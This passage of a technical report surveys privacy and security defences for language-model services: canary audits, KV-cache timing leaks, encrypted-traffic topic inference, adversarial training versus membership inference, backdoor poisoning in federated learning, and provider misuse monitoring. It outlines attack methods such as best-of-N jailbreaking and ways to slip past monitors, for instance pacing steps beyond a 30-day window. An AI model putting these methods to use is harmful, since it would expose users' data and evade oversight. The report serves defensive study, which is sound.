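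*ε* ≥ max{ log(*T*/*F*), log((1 − *F*)/(1 − *T*)) }

*T* is the share of rounds with a canary in which the auditor detects it, and *F* is the share of rounds without a canary in which the auditor reports one. If *T* is 15% and *F* is 10%, *ε* is at least log 1.5, or about 0.4.

One defence with a formal guarantee divides the private examples into groups and asks the model the same question once with each group. It counts the answers as votes, adds noise to the counts and returns the winner. A single example can change only one vote, and the noise hides a change that small.

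With this defence, accuracy rose steeply as the measured *ε* went from zero to about 0.4, then levelled off below the accuracy of an ordinary prompt. A larger privacy budget can't close the gap, because the model never sees all the examples together. An operator therefore has little reason to use more than the small budget that brings most of the benefit. For written answers, Choi and colleagues tested a method that averages numerical summaries of several answers, adds noise, and returns the closest answer from a set written without private examples. Text quality hardly improved at any budget.

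Telling the model to keep the examples secret had little effect on its usefulness, but neither that instruction nor having GPT-5 check the answers for leaks stopped the audit. The audit is a demanding test because the auditor knows the exact string to look for. The GPT-5 check did stop a cruder attack that asked for any private content, so it may stop a curious user but not someone who wants to confirm a specific suspicion.

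Private document search has a similar tradeoff between privacy and accuracy. *ScoreShield* (2026) adds noise to the similarity scores a system uses to choose which documents to retrieve. With Gemma 3 12B and *ε* = 1, accuracy fell from 55.5% to 39.4%, below the paper's baseline of 46.4%. At *ε* = 100, accuracy recovered to as much as 55.0%, but an *ε* that large guarantees practically no privacy.

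For many systems, controlling which records enter the prompt works better. If the hospital's assistant retrieves only the records that the person asking may see, no wording can make it reveal the others. This reduces accuracy only slightly, but it doesn't help when the system has to learn from many patients' cases to answer one user's question.

### Shared caches

Some leaks come from techniques that make a service faster. Before a model writes its first token, it has to process the whole prompt. Providers can store the results in a cache and reuse them when another prompt begins with the same text. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) reports that this cuts the wait for the first token from hundreds of milliseconds to tens.

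If all customers share the cache, an attacker can send a guess at the beginning of someone else's prompt and time the response. A fast response suggests that another user recently sent the same text. Prompts built from a fixed template are especially easy to guess, because the attacker can work through them one field at a time. Three fields with 100 possible values each take at most 300 guesses, instead of the million needed to try every combination. *Governing the KV Cache* cites an attack that recovered the disease from such prompts 62% of the time and the symptom description 13.5% of the time.

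Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers in autumn 2024. They detected caching at eight, seven of which shared a cache among all their users. At least five made changes after the researchers reported the problem. Fahey (2026), in *CacheProbe*, writes that most providers now keep a separate cache for each account or organisation. However, he adds that customers of a gateway that resells access could still end up sharing a cache, because the gateway may send all their requests through one account.

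Giving each customer a separate cache makes some requests slower. Suppose a response starts after 30 milliseconds if the request's opening text is cached and after 300 if it isn't. A customer who sends ten requests with the same opening text waits 300 milliseconds for the first and 30 for each of the others, an average of 57. If a shared cache already held the text, she would wait 30 milliseconds every time. A customer who sends only one request waits 300 milliseconds instead of 30. The provider also has to process the same text again for each customer, so it can serve fewer people with the same hardware.

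*Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) proposes sharing only text that isn't sensitive, such as a public document, and keeping the rest separate. This recovers some of the speed, but the system has to recognise private text correctly. *Mirage* (2026) slows down only requests that the system has put under lockdown, and barely affects other traffic. If 1% of requests wait an extra 300 milliseconds, the average delay rises by 3 milliseconds, but an honest user under lockdown would still notice the full delay.

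### Encrypted answers that reveal their topic

Chatbots usually stream their answers, sending each piece of text as soon as the model produces it. Encryption hides the words but barely changes the length of each message. Someone who watches the connection, such as an internet provider or the owner of a café's Wi-Fi, can therefore see the size and timing of each message.

McDonald and Bar Or (2025) showed in *Whisper Leak* that the sequence of encrypted packets can reveal a conversation's topic. They sent 28 commercial models many versions of a question about the legality of money laundering, along with 11,716 unrelated questions, and trained classifiers to tell the two apart using only the encrypted traffic. For 17 of the models, the best classifier scored over 98% on a measure of how well it found the target conversations without false alarms. The scores were 82% to 84% for Google's Gemini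 models and 71% to 78% for Amazon's Nova models.

Real surveillance would be harder, because few conversations concern any one topic. McDonald and Bar Or project that, for 17 models, an observer could find 5% to 20% of the conversations on a target topic without any false positives, even if only about one conversation in 10,000 were on that topic. They advise caution about this projection, and the experiment was too small to establish it. Even if a classifier made no mistakes on all 11,716 unrelated questions, its actual false positive rate could still be about 1 in 3,900. At that rate, if an observer caught 20% of the target conversations, only about 7% of the conversations flagged would be on the topic. However, a government could watch the same person for weeks, which would make a weak signal more useful.

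They tested three fixes on GPT-4o mini, which was unusually hard to protect.

| Fix | Classifier score before | After | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add random text to each message | 97.5% | 92.9% | Some extra traffic |
| Send five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in small bursts |
| Insert fake messages | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

Sending tokens in groups of five removed most of the risk for the majority of models tested. If a model writes 50 tokens a second, the text then updates ten times a second instead of 50, which few readers would mind. But group size alone doesn't guarantee protection. Gemini 2.5 Pro already sent almost 18 tokens at a time, and the classifier still scored 84% on it. OpenAI and Microsoft have added random text to their streamed answers.

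Sending messages of equal size at a constant rate would hide much more. *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* (2026) reports that such schemes more than double the bandwidth of ordinary encrypted traffic and calls them impractical. They may be more practical for chatbots, because text uses much less bandwidth than video and computing an answer costs far more than sending it. A provider could also send the complete answer at once, but a user would then see nothing for ten seconds while the model wrote 500 tokens. The answer's total length would still be visible unless the provider padded the answer.

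### Duplicates, redaction and unlearning

Developers can protect training data with less demanding methods than differential privacy, but none offers a comparable guarantee. Removing duplicates is the easiest to justify because it also saves computation. Hayes and colleagues trained one model for a single pass over a full dataset and another for two passes over half of it, so both processed the same number of tokens. Their attack's AUC was 0.620 against the first model and 0.744 against the second. The smaller dataset may explain some of the increase, but the result is consistent with repetition making records easier to detect.

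A program that looks for exact copies misses a paragraph with a few words changed. A looser search finds more copies, but it may also delete texts that are only similar, such as two patients' letters written from the same template. Removing duplicates also doesn't protect a rare record that a model memorises from a single copy.

Redaction means deleting names, addresses and other identifying details before training or before text enters a prompt. It works well for details like card numbers, which have a recognisable form and aren't needed by the model. Identity is harder to remove because, as Choi and colleagues point out, people can piece it together from what remains. For example, a letter about a 43-year-old harbour pilot with leprosy identifies him to anyone in a small port, even without his name. Deleting his age, job and disease as well would protect him, but it would make the letter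 useless to a doctor or a medical researcher.

Unlearning tries to remove a record's influence after training, for example when a patient withdraws consent. The reliable method is to retrain the model without the record, which is far too expensive to do for every request. Cheaper methods adjust the existing model until it no longer reproduces the record's text. That doesn't show the information is gone, since the model may still state the patient's diagnosis in other words. Someone who kept a copy of the old model could also compare it with the new one to find out what the developer wanted to remove. The developer of an open-weight model can't recall copies people have already downloaded.

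## Do defences against manipulation and defences of privacy help or hinder each other?

Defences against manipulation and defences of privacy can help or hinder each other. Adversarial training, which makes a model harder to fool, usually makes it easier to find out whose data the model learned from. Differential privacy can help with both aims because it limits how much any one record influences the model, which protects the person the record describes and also restrains an attacker who plants a false record. The aims conflict again when many organisations train a model together, because hiding each organisation's contribution also hides any that are poisoned.

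### What adversarial training gives away

Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, ran membership inference attacks on image classifiers trained with six defences. Three of the defences, including standard adversarial training and TRADES, train the classifier on attacked images. The other three, called verified defences, train it to minimise a calculated upper limit on the loss that any attack could cause. The images came from CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing) and Yale Face (portraits of 38 people in different lighting).

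The table shows how often the best of the simple attacks tested correctly judged whether an image was in the training set. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | TRADES | Leakiest verified defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yale Face | 55.9% | 68.8% | 65.6% | 76.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 57.1% | 64.5% | 58.8% | 52.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 57.4% | 75.7% | 67.1% | not tested |

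The study mainly measures the attack's advantage, the share of training images it flags minus the share of other images it wrongly flags. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised the advantage from about 15 to 51 percentage points. The largest increase, 4.5-fold, came from a verified defence on Yale Face. Beyond images, adversarial training also roughly doubled the advantage against a network that recognises people's movements from phone sensors.

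Song and colleagues conclude that all six defences increase the risk, but on Fashion-MNIST the verified defences lowered it almost to the level of random guessing. Those networks labelled only 75% to 90% of their own training images correctly, so they had learned little that an attack could detect. When the team trained a verified CIFAR-10 network on a training set small enough for it to learn well, the attack again did better against it than against an ordinary network (78.5% compared with 71.5%).

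These are average success rates, and the team chose the attack's cutoff to give the best result. They don't show how many people an attacker could identify with near certainty.

### Why the training images stand out

Adversarial training teaches a network to give the same answer everywhere in a small region around each training image, but this stability carries over poorly to new images. A CIFAR-10 network trained this way labelled 96.1% of its training images correctly under attack, but only 46.6% of new ones.

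An attacker can exploit this gap directly. He alters an image slightly, checks whether the network still labels it correctly, and if so guesses that it was in the training set. From the two figures above, he would be right about

(96.1% + 53.4%) / 2 ≈ 75%

of the time, almost as often as with the attack in the table. The method fails against the ordinary network, because the alterations fool it on every image, old or new. One countermeasure that Song and colleagues tested makes the network less confident in all its answers. This lowered the success of attacks that look at confidence, but it leaves the labels unchanged, so it wouldn't stop an attacker who looks only at those.

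They also removed 60 training images, ten at a time, and retrained the networks without them. Removing an image changed the robust network's confidence in it more than the ordinary network's, so each image had more influence on the robust network. The leak also grew with the strength of the defence. When networks were trained against changes of 2, 4 and 8 steps in colour value, the attack succeeded 66.5%, 72.4% and 75.7% of the time.

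### When the conflict arises

*Trade-offs between membership privacy & adversarially robust learning* (Hayes, 2020) showed that adversarial training can also make a model leak less. Hayes used an artificial task in which the label *y* is +1 or −1 and each feature is drawn from a normal distribution with mean *μy* and standard deviation *σ*. He measured leakage by the loss gap, which is the average loss on new examples minus the average loss on training examples.

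Let *s* be the largest change to a feature that the model trains against. If *s* is smaller than *μ*, adversarial training gives a larger loss gap than ordinary training whenever the number of training examples *n* exceeds

*σ*²/(2*μs*) · log((*μ* + *s*)/(*μ* − *s*)).

With *μ* = 0.1, *σ* = 1 and *s* = 0.05, this comes to about 110 examples. By Hayes's formulas, the robust model's gap is about 6% smaller than the ordinary model's with 50 examples, but 3.6 times as large with 400. Going from 50 to 400 examples shrinks the ordinary model's gap by a factor of 16 and the robust model's by a factor of about 4.

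If *s* is 2*μ*, the robust model always has the smaller gap. But a change that large makes one class look like the other, so the earlier objection to Tsipras and colleagues' artificial task applies here too.

Experiments on CIFAR-10 followed the same pattern with realistic changes of 8/255. With 200 to 500 training images, robust networks resisted membership inference better than ordinary ones. As the training set grew, the ordinary networks' leakage fell faster, and with the full set the robust networks leaked more. Few developers would rely on an image classifier trained on 500 images, so in practice they should expect robustness and privacy to conflict.

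They can reduce it by making robustness carry over better to new images. Song and colleagues added a term to the training loss that penalises differences between the network's outputs on original and altered images.

| Images | Extra term | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Membership inference success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yale Face | no | 96.7% | 77.6% | 68.8% |
| Yale Face | yes | 94.8% | 88.5% | 63.1% |
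| Fashion-MNIST | no | 90.9% | 68.1% | 64.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | yes | 87.0% | 78.7% | 51.5% |

Robustness and privacy both improved, but ordinary accuracy fell by 2 to 4 points. The attack still had more than twice the advantage against the Yale Face network that it had against an undefended network. Song and colleagues leave open whether a better training method could remove the conflict altogether.

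### A privacy guarantee for pixels

Differential privacy normally limits how much one record can change a trained model. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) applies the same mathematics to a single image, treating the image as the database and its pixels as the records. Small changes to the pixels, including adversarial ones, can then hardly change the output.

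Their method, PixelDP, adds random noise inside the network, usually just after the first layer. Everything the network computes from the noisy values inherits the guarantee. As in randomized smoothing, the operator runs the network many times with fresh noise, but averages the score for each label instead of counting answers. For any change up to a chosen length *L*, the guarantee limits each average score as follows:

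score before ≤ e^*ε* · score after + *δ*

The same limit holds with "before" and "after" exchanged. The top label's score can therefore fall no lower than (top − *δ*)/e^*ε*, and a rival's can rise no higher than e^*ε* · rival + *δ*. The answer is safe if the lowest possible top score is still above the highest possible rival score, which means

top > e^(2*ε*) · rival + (1 + e^*ε*)*δ*.

Lecuyer and colleagues used *ε* = 1 and *δ* = 0.05. With these values, if a picture has an average score of 0.92 for "cat" and 0.05 for "dog", no allowed change can bring "cat" below 0.32 or "dog" above 0.19, so the label is guaranteed to stay "cat". If the scores are 0.70 and 0.10, the bounds allow "cat" to fall to 0.24 and "dog" to rise to 0.32, so the label is not guaranteed, although a successful attack may not exist.

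Protection against larger changes needs more noise, which lowers accuracy. On CIFAR-10, accuracy without an attack fell from 95.5% to 87.0% for *L* = 0.1 and to 44.3% for *L* = 1. Even *L* = 1 does not cover the usual attack of 8/255. Certifying one answer typically took 300 noisy runs and 42 times as long as a single run.

PixelDP doesn't protect the privacy of people in the training data. Lecuyer and colleagues say so, and Song and colleagues confirmed it by attacking the published CIFAR-10 model. Their membership inference attack was right 64.4% of the time, compared with 55.9% against an ordinary network. Training with differential privacy also doesn't necessarily make a model resist altered inputs. An operator who wants both guarantees has to add noise separately for each, and each addition lowers accuracy.

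### Limiting what a poisoned record can do

Differential privacy over training records gives some protection against data poisoning, because the definition holds for any record, including one that an attacker wrote. Suppose that training on clean data has a probability *q* of producing a model with some particular fault, such as approving a certain fraudulent claim. If an attacker changes *k* records, and we ignore *δ*, that probability can rise to at most

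e^(*kε*) · *q*.

The exponent contains *k* because each additional record can multiply the probability by another factor of e^*ε*. Lecuyer and colleagues use this rule, called group privacy, to extend their guarantee to larger changes in an image.

If *q* is 0.1%, then at *ε* = 2 one poisoned record can raise the probability to at most 0.74%, and three can raise it to at most about 40%. With four records the formula gives more than 100%, so it guarantees nothing. At *ε* = 0.1, it still gives some protection against up to 69 records, but few developers could train a useful model with so small a privacy budget. An attacker who buys a lapsed web domain may control far more than 69 records.

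Real attacks may do less damage than the formula allows, because clipping keeps any single record from dominating an update. But some attackers plant a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when an input contains a rare trigger. Clean records seldom contain the trigger, so they do little to counteract the poisoned ones, and the attacker may not need to poison many.

Clipping and noise also apply equally to planted records and unusual honest ones. Settings strict enough to suppress 50 poisoned letters would therefore tend to suppress the 50 rare-disease letters in the earlier hospital example.

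### Hidden updates in federated learning

In federated learning, many parties train one model without pooling their data. For example, each hospital in a group trains the current model on its own letters and sends a central server only the resulting changes to the parameters, called an update. The server adds up the updates, uses the total to change the model and starts the next round.

An update can itself reveal something about the letters, so the hospitals may use secure aggregation, which lets the server learn only the total. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2024) describes a version in which each party adds a random mask to its update and the server receives only the sum of the masks. Say three hospitals want to change one parameter by 2, 3 and −1, and their masks are 50, 81 and 19. The server receives 52, 84 and 18, adds them to get 154, subtracts the masks' total of 150 and is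 left with 4. (Real systems use much larger masks and arithmetic that wraps around, so that a masked value gives nothing away.)

Suppose the third hospital is malicious and sends 300 instead of −1, so the server's total is 305. The server may notice that the total is unusual, but it can't tell which hospital caused it. With thousands of participants, a smaller manipulation would not show in the total. *SparseFed* (2021) reports that every known defence against poisoned updates needs some check on what each party sends, but secure aggregation is designed to prevent the server from seeing individual updates.

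Secure aggregation also has privacy gaps. If one hospital misses a round and little else has changed, the server can subtract one round's total from the other's and roughly recover that hospital's update. *Armadillo* (2025) cites an attack that infers private data from totals over many rounds, and another in which a malicious server gets around secure aggregation by sending different parties different models. Its protocol counters the second attack by having each party report a hash (a short fingerprint) of the model it received.

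### Checking an update without seeing it

The simplest check limits the length of each update, defined as for changes to an image, so that an attacker can't multiply his update by 100 to outweigh everyone else. *Armadillo* cites a study of backdoor attacks in which a limit at the 90th percentile of honest updates almost stopped this attack. Such a limit also affects the longest tenth of honest updates, which may come from hospitals with unusual patients. But the server can't measure the length of a masked update, and a malicious party won't respect the limit voluntarily.

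*RoFL* (2021) solves this with zero-knowledge proofs, which show the server that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Each hospital sends a commitment to every number in its update. The hospital can't change a number it has committed to, and the server can't read it, but the server can add commitments together. The hospital also sends a proof that all the numbers are within a limit, or that the sum of their squares is. The server checks the proofs, leaves out any hospital whose proof fails, and recovers only the total of the remaining updates.

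Verifying the proofs takes most of the server's added time, while recovering the total takes only 0.46 seconds for 524,000 parameters. For large models, the amount of data each party has to send is a bigger problem. The range proofs stay small because their combined size grows only with the logarithm of the number of parameters, but every parameter needs its own commitment. If a commitment takes 32 bytes, a common size, and an ordinary parameter takes 4, an update with 524,000 parameters grows from about 2 megabytes to 17. For a model with a billion parameters, each party would have to send at least 32 gigabytes every round.

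*RoFL* reduces the work by checking only a random sample of parameters against the limit. If the server checks 500 parameters, an attacker who exceeds the limit in 1% of them all has less than a 1% chance of escaping detection. An attacker who exceeds it in only ten of the 524,000 will almost always escape, but has far fewer parameters to work with. *RoFL* reports almost the same protection from sampling as from a full check.

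In *PINE* (2023), each party splits its update among several servers, which check its length together without any of them learning the update. According to *SparseFed*, such proofs add little overhead compared with secure aggregation itself, which can take many minutes when participants drop out, and some operators skip secure aggregation for that reason. Without it, the server can shorten any update that is too long, but it also sees what every party sent.

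A limit on length also helps privacy. Like clipping in DP-SGD, it bounds the size of each contribution, so once the server can enforce the limit, adding the right amount of noise to the total gives each party a differential privacy guarantee.

However, a proof of an update's length does not show its purpose. An attacker can send updates of normal length in every round, all pushing the model toward the same backdoor, and *Armadillo* acknowledges that more sophisticated attacks get past such limits. *ByzSFL* (2025) describes a stricter check called Krum, which measures how far each update lies from the others, but this requires the server to compare updates that secure aggregation hides. Proving more about an update also requires more computation from each participant, as *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) points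 out, so practical systems tend to keep their proofs simple.

### Predicting side effects

Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023), in *SoK*, propose that two properties explain most side effects of this kind. One is overfitting, the gap between a model's accuracy on its training data and on new data. The other is memorisation, which they measure for one record at a time:

memorisation = *P*(correct label, trained with the record) − *P*(correct label, trained without it)

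If a network labels a patient's scan correctly 95% of the time when the scan was in its training data and 20% of the time when it wasn't, the score is 0.75, the difference between the two rates. A defence should make membership inference easier if it increases either property and harder if it reduces them.

Larger training sets reduce overfitting, while larger models tend to overfit and memorise more. Models are also more likely to memorise records from rare classes and records close to the boundary between two labels. The results above are mostly consistent with these patterns. In the tests by Song and colleagues, larger adversarially trained networks fitted their training images better under attack and leaked more about them. The verified defences on Fashion-MNIST prevented the networks from fitting the data, and the leak disappeared.

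The framework also suggests conflicts unrelated to adversarial examples. Some developers watermark a model by training it on a few odd examples with chosen labels, so they can later prove that a copy was stolen. The watermark works only if the model memorises those examples. Training with differential privacy limits memorisation, so it should weaken the watermark and make theft harder to prove.

Duddu and colleagues used the framework to predict two interactions that nobody had studied, and their experiments confirmed both. This is better evidence than fitting old results, since a list of many factors can explain almost anything afterwards. But the framework predicts only the direction of an effect, not its size, and developers can't use it to tell which of two opposing factors is stronger. *Amulet* (2025), a software library for measuring these interactions, notes that the factors have not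 yet been comprehensively evaluated.

Song and colleagues, Hayes, and Lecuyer and colleagues all ran their experiments on classifiers, so applying the results to language models takes guesswork. Language models can memorise individual passages even when they overfit very little on average. Training a model on general text to resist prompt injection probably adds little privacy risk for any one person. The risk should be higher if the developer trains repeatedly on a small set of private letters, because fine-tuned models leak far more than models trained once on web text. The five defensive tokens described earlier should be safer, since they leave the model's weights unchanged. A developer can test these guesses by running the same membership inference attack on the model with and without the defence.

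## Can a provider detect misuse without reading its customers' data?

A provider can detect misuse without letting its employees read customers' data, but its software still has to read it. The software also needs a store of past prompts and answers, because some attacks can be detected only across many requests. During 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI took different positions on who should hold that store, and both now offer some business customers the option to hold it themselves. Storing the data with the customer is still less private than keeping nothing, because a copy exists.

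### Why one exchange is not enough

Under zero data retention, a safeguard classifier can still check each request as it arrives, but the provider then discards the text. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* gives an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software, then, in a later conversation, asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. A system administrator might ask either question, but together they look more like preparation for a break-in.

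Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* mentions best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will work. If each variation independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who sends 300 has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

A stolen access key is harder to spot. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, each of the thief's requests looks ordinary on its own. A change in the pattern reveals the theft, for example when a key used for a year to summarise insurance claims during office hours is suddenly used at night to ask about network scanning.

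Bayes' rule shows how much more a provider can learn by combining an account's requests. Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, and attackers send a certain kind of request twice as often as honest users do. One such request raises the chance that the account belongs to an attacker to about 1 in 5,000. If the requests are independent, ten of them multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and raise the chance to about 9%. Twenty raise it to about 99%. Real requests are seldom independent, since an honest security tester also asks many related questions, so combining them provides less evidence than this calculation suggests.

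A provider could do this calculation by storing one running score per account, without keeping any text. Times and network addresses would also reveal some stolen keys. But a score doesn't record which company Houze's imaginary user asked about, so it can't show that the two questions concern the same target. Text is most useful when the meaning of one request depends on another. The argument for storing text therefore holds for some attacks, but it doesn't establish how long a provider must keep it. Help Net Security notes that Anthropic never argued that detection requires 30 days in particular.

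### The 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began requiring that all prompts and answers for its Mythos-class models, which include Fable 5, be kept for 30 days. The rule overrode zero data retention on every platform, including the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds. Customers could keep zero retention for older models. Nothing changed for people with consumer accounts, whose conversations Anthropic already stored.

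As originally worded, the rule let Anthropic employees read a conversation only if it had been flagged for potential serious harm or the customer asked in writing. Only a small group of approved reviewers had access, their tools prevented copying, and a tamper-proof log recorded each access. Anthropic deleted the data after 30 days unless it was part of a safety investigation or had to be kept by law.

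A later version, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, is looser. It drops the word "serious" and gives flagged content as only one example of when people may read a conversation. It also lets Anthropic keep any content its systems flag for more than 30 days, even without an investigation. TechRadar's *Microsoft limits employee use of Claude Fable 5 over data retention concerns* puts the limit for flagged content at two years. Because misuse filters flag many honest requests, some of the data kept longest will belong to customers who did nothing wrong.

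TechRadar also reports that Microsoft restricted its employees' use of Fable 5 while its legal and compliance teams reviewed the rule. According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, a DeepLearning.AI article, many businesses declined to use the model. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a reasoning benchmark, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because that would have exposed its private questions.

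Customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS) also had trouble finding out who would hold their data. Anthropic's page said that data from Bedrock, the AWS service for renting models, would stay in the customer's AWS environment. But AWS required customers to choose a setting, "provider_data_share", under which AWS would retain their data and share it with model providers. The security analysts at Securosis complained that AWS had introduced this without warning, and that a single command switched it on for a whole account. InfoQ (2026) reports that on 12 June AWS said Anthropic had asked it to withdraw both models because of a US export control directive. Customers who had switched on sharing to use the models had to switch it off themselves.

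In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic predicted that the rule would "be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". It also said the rule could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not adopt a similar one, but called the rule essential for detecting attacks that span many requests.

### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI didn't follow. On 19 August it published OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), which promised to keep offering zero retention to eligible business customers and previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. It works in four steps:

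1. The customer's prompts and answers go into storage that the customer controls, or into OpenAI's storage, encrypted with keys that the customer controls.
2. Automated systems read related interactions together and look for patterns of misuse.
3. If they find one, OpenAI receives the category and severity of the alert but no content. It can use this signal to decide whether to act against the account.
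4. The customer receives the full alert and investigates it with its own records. It can choose to show OpenAI the content, for example to appeal.

The one exception is images flagged as apparent child sexual abuse, which OpenAI keeps for people to review, even under zero retention, because the law requires it to report such images.

OpenAI's promise is weaker in its current terms than in the August post. Its API terms let it make a model ineligible for zero retention for particular customers, with prior written notice. It can then keep their content in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure, and people may review those logs only if the law requires it. OpenAI can go further and let its staff read content that its classifiers flag if it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. Whether a customer keeps zero retention therefore depends partly on how OpenAI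 judges the risk.

The terms also set a default retention period of 30 days for abuse-monitoring logs. So the two companies treated most business customers much the same, and their dispute was about the minority who had negotiated zero retention.

### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

On 1 September, Anthropic announced its own compromise in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. It had worked on the design with more than 100 customers, including large US banks. Many of these customers accepted the case for monitoring but could not easily let another company hold their data. They would have had to notify their own customers and update contracts, and some are bound by rules on who may see legal material or drug-safety reports.

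The public beta opened on 23 November. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) explains that prompts and answers go into the customer's cloud storage, under the customer's encryption keys and access rules, and that Anthropic and the cloud provider keep no copy after the transfer. On Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, the cloud provider runs the monitoring in its own environment.

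Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, reports for Bloomberg that Anthropic's software makes occasional 15-minute scans of the stored data. The software looks for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, signs of stolen credentials, and agents that go beyond what their users intended. When it finds something, it creates a "Safety Case" for the customer's security team. According to Abdullahi, in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, a case lists the type of harm, the status of the case and the identifiers of the flagged transcripts, but contains no prompts or answers. The team reviews the transcripts and reports back to Anthropic. On Anthropic's own platform, it should respond within seven days.

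Early accounts differ on whether Anthropic learns of an alert. Anthropic announced in September that flags go directly to the customer and that no Anthropic employee needs to review them. In November, Jon Turow, who leads safeguards for the company's most capable models, told Metz that Anthropic also gets an alert but can't open the related data. Abdullahi likewise writes that Anthropic receives monitoring metadata. The accounts are compatible if the September announcement describes who reviews the content. The November reports are more specific about what Anthropic receives.

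| | Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Where the data sits | Customer's storage or OpenAI's | Customer's cloud storage |
| Who controls the keys | Customer | Customer |
| What the AI company receives | Category and severity of an alert | An alert and metadata |
| Who investigates | Customer, who may share content | Customer, who reports back |
| Who pays for customer-held storage | Customer | Customer |

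Storage should be cheap. A company that sends and receives a billion tokens a day produces about 4 gigabytes of text, or 120 gigabytes over 30 days. Storing that much costs a few dollars a month at common cloud prices, before charges for reading and writing. Anthropic charges nothing for the system, and Turow expects the storage fees to be "immaterial".

Staff time could cost far more. Suppose a bank has a million conversations a month, and each alert takes half an hour to investigate. If the monitoring wrongly flags one conversation in 10,000, the bank spends 50 hours a month on false alarms. At one in 1,000, the bank spends 500 hours, which is the work of about three full-time employees.

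Investigating a stolen key may be especially hard. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) reports that the stored logs can include the model's reasoning, and that the customer's staff can't read them directly. If the company keeps other records, its security team can look up an employee's conversation there. But a thief who uses the key from his own computer bypasses the company's software, so the protected log may be the only record of what he asked. The team would then need another way to read the flagged transcript.

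Abdullahi lists several kinds of data that the beta doesn't cover, including uploaded files, results of batch jobs and sessions of Anthropic's managed agents. The beta also excludes workspaces set up for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, so a hospital can't rely on the system in such a workspace.

The 30-day rule remains the default. Anthropic's *Covered Models* applies it to the newest models too, including Fable 5.2, which joined the list in November. Eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero retention for their own internal applications during the transition, but Anthropic may withdraw this option. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* says this option ends on Bedrock on 31 December 2026, after which AWS will keep all traffic for up to 30 days. AWS now says it doesn't share this data with outside model providers, whereas its June setting required sharing.

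### Is this as private as keeping nothing?

Anthropic's announcement, quoted in CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, promised "complete privacy (the same as a zero data retention policy)". That is roughly true of what Anthropic's employees can see, but the new system requires the customer to keep a copy of the data for 30 days, whereas under ordinary zero retention nobody has to keep one.

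Keeping another copy of employees' conversations with the model adds little risk for a bank that already records them, but it creates a new risk for a law firm that deliberately keeps no record. Encryption helps if someone steals the stored files without the keys, and the protected format may stop an intruder who has only an ordinary employee's access rights. Encryption helps less if the intruder can run software with the same permissions as the monitoring system.

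A court can also demand stored data. In May 2025, the court hearing The New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT logs it would normally have deleted, including conversations users had erased. The duty to preserve new logs ended on 26 September 2025, though OpenAI had to keep those it had already preserved. The court separately ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld that order in January 2026.

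OpenAI said customers with zero retention were unaffected because it never had their data. A company that stores its own logs can't say that if it is sued. A court could order it to preserve the logs, which would stop the 30-day deletion. According to DeepLearning.AI's article, neither AI company has said whether a court could obtain such logs in a suit against the AI company instead of the customer.

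Customer storage also leaves the customer to decide what happens after an alert. This works well if the customer is the victim of a stolen key or a misbehaving agent, but badly if the customer is the attacker, such as a front company, or if the person reviewing the alert is the insider who caused it. Anthropic's own alert provides some protection, since the company could suspend an account without seeing its conversations. But it would have to base that decision on a label and what the suspected customer told it.

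### What outsiders cannot check

Neither company's announcement gives a detection rate or a false positive rate. Without these, outsiders can't tell how much security the stored data provides, or whether a system that has access to less content also catches fewer attacks. DeepLearning.AI complained in a summer article that neither company had defined what its software counts as unsafe or published an independent audit. OpenAI promised a technical white paper for September, and its terms now refer to one.

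Anthropic hasn't said how much past traffic its monitoring covers. If the software can compare only the last 30 days of traffic, it can never compare two steps by an attacker who takes one every 31 days. An attack at that pace would be very slow, but a state-sponsored group might accept that. Separate storage may also make it harder to connect attacks across customers. Anthropic's distillation case involved about 24,000 accounts, and a scan of one customer's data would have found only a tiny part of it. The metadata that Anthropic receives might link some accounts if it is detailed enough.

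### Summaries instead of transcripts

A provider can do some monitoring with only an overall picture of how people use its system. Anthropic's Clio, introduced in December 2024, shows analysts how people use Claude without showing them individual conversations. A Claude model first summarises each conversation, leaving out names and other private details. Software then groups similar summaries, and a model writes a title and description for each group. Clio discards groups with too few users or conversations and automatically checks the rest for private details.

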